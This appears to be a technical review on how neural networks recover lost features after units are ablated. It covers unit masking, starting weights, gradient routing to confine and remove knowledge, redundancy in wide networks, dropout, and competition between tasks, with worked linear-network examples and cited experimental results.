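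These networks learned from scratch, whereas a damaged network begins retraining with large weights and many features already in place. Applying the formula to recovery is therefore an extrapolation. None of the retraining studies described above tested whether outgoing weights or existing alignment predict which surviving units take over the lost feature. Researchers could measure both right after the ablation and compare them with the outcome.

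### How the experimenter disables the unit

The removed unit may be the best candidate for relearning the feature. Suppose it had an outgoing weight of 3 and the experimenter set only its incoming weights to zero. The squared outgoing weights are now 9, 4 and 1, so the old unit regains 64% of the feature and the survivors learn 29% and 7%. If the experimenter instead masks the unit, forcing its output to 0 throughout retraining, the survivors again split the feature 80/20. The feature therefore mostly returns to the old unit in the first experiment but relocates in the second, even though the immediate damage is identical.

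| Set to zero | Linear unit | ReLU unit without a bias |
|---|---|---|
| Output, throughout retraining | Cannot recover | Cannot recover |
| Incoming weights, once | Can recover | Normally stays dead |
| Outgoing weights, once | Can recover | Can recover if some relevant inputs activate it |
| Both sets of weights, once | Stays dead | Stays dead |

A masked unit receives no gradient because its weights can't affect the output. Those weights may stay unchanged. If they do, removing the mask immediately restores the old detector.

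A ReLU unit with zero incoming weights and no bias always receives a weighted sum of 0. The ReLU has a corner there, so its slope is undefined. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021) notes that the software libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow set the slope to 0, so the incoming weights get no gradient. The outgoing weights get none either, because the unit's output is 0. A positive bias would keep the unit active and let it learn. GELU, the smoother function in GPT-2 and DistilBERT, would also let it learn, because its slope at zero is 0.5. A neuron in those models can therefore recover if only its incoming weights are zeroed.

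Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, proved that gradient descent can't change a unit's incoming weights if the unit's slope is zero on every input, whatever the task. But a silent unit with nonzero weights may become active again if changes in earlier layers alter its inputs. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) cites evidence that units dead at the start of training recover only slowly when their inputs are far from zero on average.

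Training can also include terms that act directly on the weights. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) penalizes overlap between the incoming weights of units in a layer, which can move a dead unit's weights to values at which some inputs activate it. The penalty wouldn't revive a unit whose incoming weights are all exactly zero, because the penalty's gradient is also zero there.

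In the face and object experiment, the object filters that regained their role must have received a usable gradient. In experiments where the old units stayed inactive, the network may have had no way to reuse them. Anyone reporting that a feature returned or relocated therefore needs to state exactly what they set to zero and for how long.

### Starting weights and early training

Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. This property, called permutation symmetry, means that a layer of 512 units has 512! equivalent arrangements. All of them fit the training data equally well, so the starting weights and any randomness during training determine which unit learns to detect dog heads.

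If two units started with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they would receive identical gradients and never specialize. Joudaki and colleagues tested this by widening trained networks with exact copies of their units. The copies stayed identical under ordinary gradient descent and under Adam. Dropout separated them, and one step of random noise 1% as large as the gradient also separated them in simple networks. In vision transformers, the copies separated but did not move far apart.

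Adnan and colleagues provide evidence that the starting weights largely determine the solution a network finds. On CIFAR-100, they pruned 90% of a network's weights and trained the remaining weights five times from the same early values. Pairs of the resulting networks disagreed on an average of 11.7% of test images. Networks trained from other starting weights, with the pruning pattern reordered to fit, disagreed on 27.8%. The second group was about 3 points less accurate, which explains some of the difference. Disagreement also doesn't show where any feature is. Still, the finding fits the ResNet-50 result, where resetting pruned networks to their early weights probably helped units keep their concepts.

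Researchers have also chosen the starting directions of features. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate one layer of a language model using sparse features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that features started at the directions of the layer's own neurons stay aligned with them through training. With random starts, some neurons have no matching feature. This is direct evidence that the starting direction affects where a feature ends up, though in some setups many features persist only because training barely moves them.

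In a theoretical model, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) finds that candidate features compete within each neuron, and the one that starts strongest wins. The proof makes simplifying assumptions about the starting weights. *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) similarly distinguishes "lucky" neurons, which keep growing toward the relevant feature, from "unlucky" ones, which hardly change.

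Independently trained networks differ in more than the order of their units. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starts and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across models. Reordering can't match the rest one to one. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that the shared neurons appear early in training and that over 80% remain shared at later stages. Because these neurons are an unusual minority, others may be less stable.

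### Choosing where a feature goes

If early differences reinforce themselves, researchers should be able to choose a feature's location by directing its first updates. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to do this by blocking selected gradients during training, so that chosen data train only chosen parts of a network.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 64-million-parameter language model on children's stories in English and Spanish. In each transformer block, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons for Spanish. They updated only these parts on text labeled Spanish and switched them off for text labeled English. They trained the whole model normally on unlabeled text.

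When researchers left 20% of the Spanish text unlabeled, about 144 million tokens, the model still learned most of its Spanish in the reserved parts. After they removed those parts, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. Measurements in a model trained with perfect labels showed that Spanish text mostly changed the reserved parts even when no gradients were blocked. We would expect this from the linear network, where units that already respond to a feature receive larger updates to their outgoing weights. These measurements are also the most direct test of self-reinforcement in a language model, though the test was small.

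Shilov and colleagues used the same method to confine knowledge of biology to reserved parts of a 254-million-parameter model, then removed those parts. The model then needed 350 steps of retraining to match the biology performance of a model trained normally on all the data. A model trained without biology and related articles also needed 350 steps, while a model that had learned biology normally and then been trained to suppress it needed only 50. The rest of the network therefore seems to have kept little knowledge of biology that could speed up relearning.

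### Redundant copies in wide networks

In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021) measured how the number of surplus units grows with a network's width. They counted units as prunable if removing them left most of the network's answers unchanged, and as redundant if a weighted sum of other units could reproduce their activations. In ImageNet classifiers, doubling the width multiplied the number of prunable units by 3.2 to 3.9 and the number of redundant units by 1.8 to 2.2.

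A unit can duplicate another without being safe to remove. For example, two identical units might have outgoing weights of 5 and −4. Together they contribute 1 times their shared activation, but removing the first changes this to −4 times, and removing the second changes it to 5 times. Casper and colleagues found that the scale of the starting weights affected which kind of surplus unit developed, duplicate or removable, so two networks with equal accuracy can respond quite differently to ablation.

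Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, tested how much information random subsets of units contain. They took image classifiers trained on ImageNet and trained a new linear classifier on a random subset of neurons from the second-to-last layer. On CIFAR-10, a classifier using 20% of the 2,048 neurons in that layer of ResNet50 came within 5% of the accuracy of one using the full layer.

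The next table shows the share of neurons they could discard at random while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flower species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% |

When Nanda and colleagues made the layer narrower and retrained the network, the redundancy fell considerably. This supports the idea that the layer's width is a cause of the redundancy.

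Each subset had its own newly trained classifier, so the results show what information remains, but not that the original network could use it. Retraining the later layers of a damaged network might do much the same as training a new classifier. Redundancy also affects retraining in the damaged layer. If three units each supply a third of a feature and one disappears, the other two already align with the missing part and have a head start in learning it. Most of the recovery could then come from strengthening units that already carry the feature, which would not meet the second condition for relocation.

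### Dropout

Dropout randomly silences units during training, so a network does better if it doesn't depend heavily on any one of them. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, worked out the effect in the same kind of linear network as above. On average, dropout adds a penalty to the squared error:

penalty = λ Σ a_i² ‖w_i‖²

Here λ is the fraction of units dropped divided by the fraction kept. If one unit supplies a whole feature of size 1, the sum is 1. With the 80/20 split it is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and with an even split it is 0.5. Retraining with dropout would therefore push the two survivors toward equal shares. Mianjy and colleagues proved that in the best solution, the product of incoming and outgoing weight sizes is the same for every hidden unit. Removing one of two equal linear units still loses half of the feature, because each unit holds a share of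 it rather than a full copy.

Experiments with nonlinear networks suggest that dropout produces only limited redundancy. Morcos and colleagues trained digit classifiers with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout. The networks lost little training accuracy until the researchers removed more units than the fraction dropped in training, after which networks trained on shuffled labels deteriorated quickly. Morcos and colleagues had predicted this pattern because a network needs only enough redundant copies to survive the dropout it encounters. They inferred these copies from robustness rather than finding them in particular units. With correct labels, networks trained at all three rates were about equally robust. Casper and colleagues likewise found that dropout had only a modest effect on how the number of surplus units grows with width.

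The evidence for language models is less direct. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained BERT models with and without dropout, then tried to change individual facts in them. One editing method worked better on the models trained without dropout, while another worked equally well on both. They hypothesize that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, but they did not look for the copies. Dropout can't be the only source of redundancy, since wide networks also develop it without dropout.

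### Competition between tasks

A survivor with a strong outgoing weight is a poor replacement if another task depends on the same unit. Suppose the first survivor, with an outgoing weight of 2 to the damaged task, also has a weight of 2 to another task that shouldn't respond to the missing feature. The second survivor connects only to the damaged task, with a weight of 1. Retraining the incoming weights on the damaged task alone gives the same 80/20 split as before. If retraining includes both tasks, any amount of the feature in the first survivor causes an error in the other task. The only solution with no error puts the whole feature in the second survivor.

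A feature can also return to its old unit because of competition. Suppose the removed unit from the earlier example is put back, with its incoming weights at zero and an outgoing weight of 3 to the damaged task alone. It regains 64% of the feature if retraining covers one task. If retraining covers both tasks, the first surviving unit is no longer available, and the restored unit regains 90%.

This may be why the network that Miao and Dobs retrained relied more on its old face filters when retraining also covered objects. But they didn't measure which surviving filters both tasks used, so this explanation is an inference. They could test it by giving the retrained layer extra filters. If competition for units caused the reuse, the network should then depend less on its old face filters.

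When retraining leaves a task out, the units that served it can switch to another task's features. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) simulates a network in which some neurons detect a feature for one task while the network trains on a second task. In one run, these neurons reached an alignment of about 0.8 with the second task's feature before the neurons assigned to that task had finished learning it. When the training labels came from a weaker model, the neurons kept their original feature. How much a feature displaces others therefore depends on the training signal as well as the number of units available.
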